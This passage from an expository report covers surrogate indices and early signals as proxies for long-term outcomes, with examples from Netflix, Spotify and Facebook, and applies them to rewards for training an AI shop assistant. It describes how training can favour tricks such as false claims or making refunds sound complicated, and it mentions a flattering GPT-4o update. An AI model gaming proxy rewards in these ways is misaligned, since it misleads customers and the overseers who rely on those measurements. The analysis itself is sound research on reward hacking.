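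The older records can also mislead. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an unrecorded factor, such as free time, may make people use a product more both early on and later. An index built on such records overstates how much extra early use will increase later use. In the worst case, a change raises early engagement but lowers long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a method for estimating long-term effects despite such hidden causes, so researchers still regard this as an open problem.

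### How well early signals have worked

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with the results measured on day 63 at Netflix. The statistical conclusions matched about 95% of the time. But the early predictions picked out only 65–79% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the day-63 results. High agreement is easy to achieve when most changes do little. If one change in ten works, a method that misses a third of the working changes and makes no other mistakes still agrees with the later result 97% of the time.

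The Netflix index used early values of the same quantity the company wanted to predict. Participants in the workshop found such simple signals hard to beat, but mostly judged them by whether they led to the right decision, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect. The signals do worse when short-term and long-term interests conflict. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) describes a company that wanted to choose which customers to target to raise revenue over 18 months. Choosing them by the revenue they brought in over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. From the second month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from those based on the real 18-month revenue.

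Spotify's experiment shows how much a company can gain by not waiting for long-term results. Spotify wants to recommend podcasts that people will keep playing. It measures this by counting the days they listen to a show in the 60 days after discovering it. Its earlier system was trained only on data from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days before, so it gave every newer show the same default score.

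The method in *Impatient Bandits* learns from older shows how listening on one day relates to listening on later days. As each day of data on a new show arrives, the method updates its estimate for that show and its uncertainty about the estimate. Suppose past shows averaged eight return days over the whole period, and each extra return day in the first week went with five more over the whole period. If a new show is 0.8 days above average in its first week, the simple prediction is 12 days (8 + 5 × 0.8). With few listeners, the estimate might move only halfway from 8 to 12, and with thousands it would move almost all the way.

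Zhang and colleagues at Spotify prove that such early information multiplies the upper limit on regret from waiting by $e^{-V}$, ignoring a rounding error. $V$ measures how much the early days add to what completed 60-day records reveal about a show's eventual average. If they add nothing, $V$ is 0 and the learner gains nothing by looking early. If $V$ is 1, the limit falls by 63%.

In simulations based on real listening data, the method did almost as well as an imaginary system that could see all 60 days of listening immediately. A system that looked only at whether people returned on the second day made poor choices throughout. Without the knowledge from older shows, the method did about as badly as a system that waited the full 60 days.

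Spotify then ran an A/B test in a service with hundreds of millions of users. Both groups got recommendations aimed at 60-day listening, but only one group's system used incomplete records:

| Change compared with waiting 60 days | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries per recommendation seen | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| Days of listening over 60 days, per recommendation seen | over +50% | +7% |
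| Minutes of listening over 60 days, per recommendation seen | over +50% | over +10% |

The two groups saw about the same number of recommendations, so the gains came from choosing better shows. This is strong evidence that early signals can speed up learning about a long-term measure, but the measure was listening, which isn't the same as satisfaction. Spotify's system also chose among shows that other people had made, so it could favour a show with good early signs but couldn't redesign one to produce them. A policy in training writes its own replies, so it could learn to write ones that produce good early signals.

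### How gaming returns

The workshop participants gave an example of "metric gaming". In past experiments, changes that increased engagement on day 7 may also have increased it on day 60. A team told to raise day-7 engagement can send everybody a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement then goes up, but the reason it used to predict day-60 engagement no longer applies.

Several platforms have seen early and late effects point in opposite directions, according to Sigerson and colleagues:

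| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook stopped ranking down clickbait and similar content for some users | Most measures of activity rose in the first month | Activity was lower after two years |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower | Watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks | Watch time was higher after three months |
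| Bing deliberately made search results worse | People put more effort into refining their searches | People came back less often |

A developer who trained on the early effect would have made the wrong choice in each of these cases, at least if they treated extra searches as a good sign. But most participants thought that reversals were rare, and that they seem more common in published work because they are interesting. Microsoft reported that it could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

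This is less reassuring for AI training than for ordinary product changes. Engineers propose changes for many reasons, whereas training searches for whatever raises the signal. Suppose 20 of 1,000 possible changes to the assistant are tricks that raise the early signal by 4 points and harm customers later. The effects of the other 980 on that signal average zero, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the shop picked changes at random, 2% would be tricks, but if it picked the 20 with the highest early signal, nearly all would be, because an ordinary change would hardly ever reach 4 points.

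Combining more early signals makes gaming harder, since a trick then has to raise several measurements at once. But the policy can still gain by changing whichever measurement is easiest to influence. The shop's refund requests would fall if the assistant sold better laptops, but also if it made refunds sound complicated. An index learned from past records can't distinguish these two causes unless it includes a measurement that differs between them, such as whether the laptop matches the form the customer filled in before the chat.

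The participants concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few can show whether an early signal still works. But companies tend to end experiments early when a change has an obviously large effect, especially a bad one, so they have little long-term evidence about how their signals behave when something goes badly wrong. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update within days. That was right for its users, but it meant nobody could compare their early ratings with how they would have felt after six months.

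### Correcting many early judgements with a few late ones

A developer can keep the speed of early signals and use a small number of late outcomes to measure how far off they are. Suppose a model predicts an average satisfaction of 0.80 across 10,000 interactions. The shop picks 200 of them at random, follows them up in April, and finds that real satisfaction was 0.25 lower than predicted on average. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 0.80 − 0.25 = 0.55. In general, with predictions $f_i$ and late outcomes $Y_j$,

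$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (Y_j - f_j)$$

where $N$ is the 10,000 predictions and $n$ the 200 follow-ups. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the corrected estimate is about $0.4/\sqrt{200}$, or 0.028, so the true average probably lies between 0.49 and 0.61. The shop could also ignore the predictions and average the 200 late outcomes. If those have a standard deviation of 0.5, it would need about 310 follow-ups for the same precision. Good predictions therefore save some follow-ups, and poor ones save none.

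The correction works even when the predictions are badly biased, but only if the 200 customers are a random sample and nearly all of them answer. If the shop followed up only the customers who complained, it would subtract far too much.

An accurate average is enough to decide whether to keep a policy or which of two policies to release. It isn't enough to train one. Suppose half of the 10,000 chats were honest and half contained a false claim:

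| | Honest chats | Chats with a false claim | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted satisfaction | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Real satisfaction in April | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Prediction minus 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Subtracting 0.25 from every reward gives the right average, but false claims still earn 0.10 more than honesty. Training responds to differences between rewards, so the policy would learn to make false claims just as it did before.

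To fix the rewards, the shop has to estimate the error separately for each kind of chat. With 100 follow-ups of each kind, it would find an error of about zero for honest chats and about −0.50 for the others, each with a standard error of 0.04. But the shop has to be able to tell the kinds apart, and it needs more follow-ups as the number of kinds grows. If the same 200 follow-ups are split among 50 kinds, each kind gets four and the standard error rises to 0.2. Bringing it back to 0.04 takes 5,000 follow-ups. The shop could instead train a model to predict the error from the text of the chat, so that follow-ups on one chat help estimate the error for similar chats. But that model would miss some errors, and the policy could learn to exploit them.

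Even the average correction becomes outdated when the policy changes. Suppose further training raises the share of chats with a false claim from 50% to 90%. Predicted satisfaction rises from 0.80 to 0.84, so the estimate using the old correction rises from 0.55 to 0.59, while real satisfaction falls from 0.55 to 0.39. To detect the fall, the shop needs follow-ups from the new policy's chats, and those customers will need another three months to find out whether their laptops suit them.
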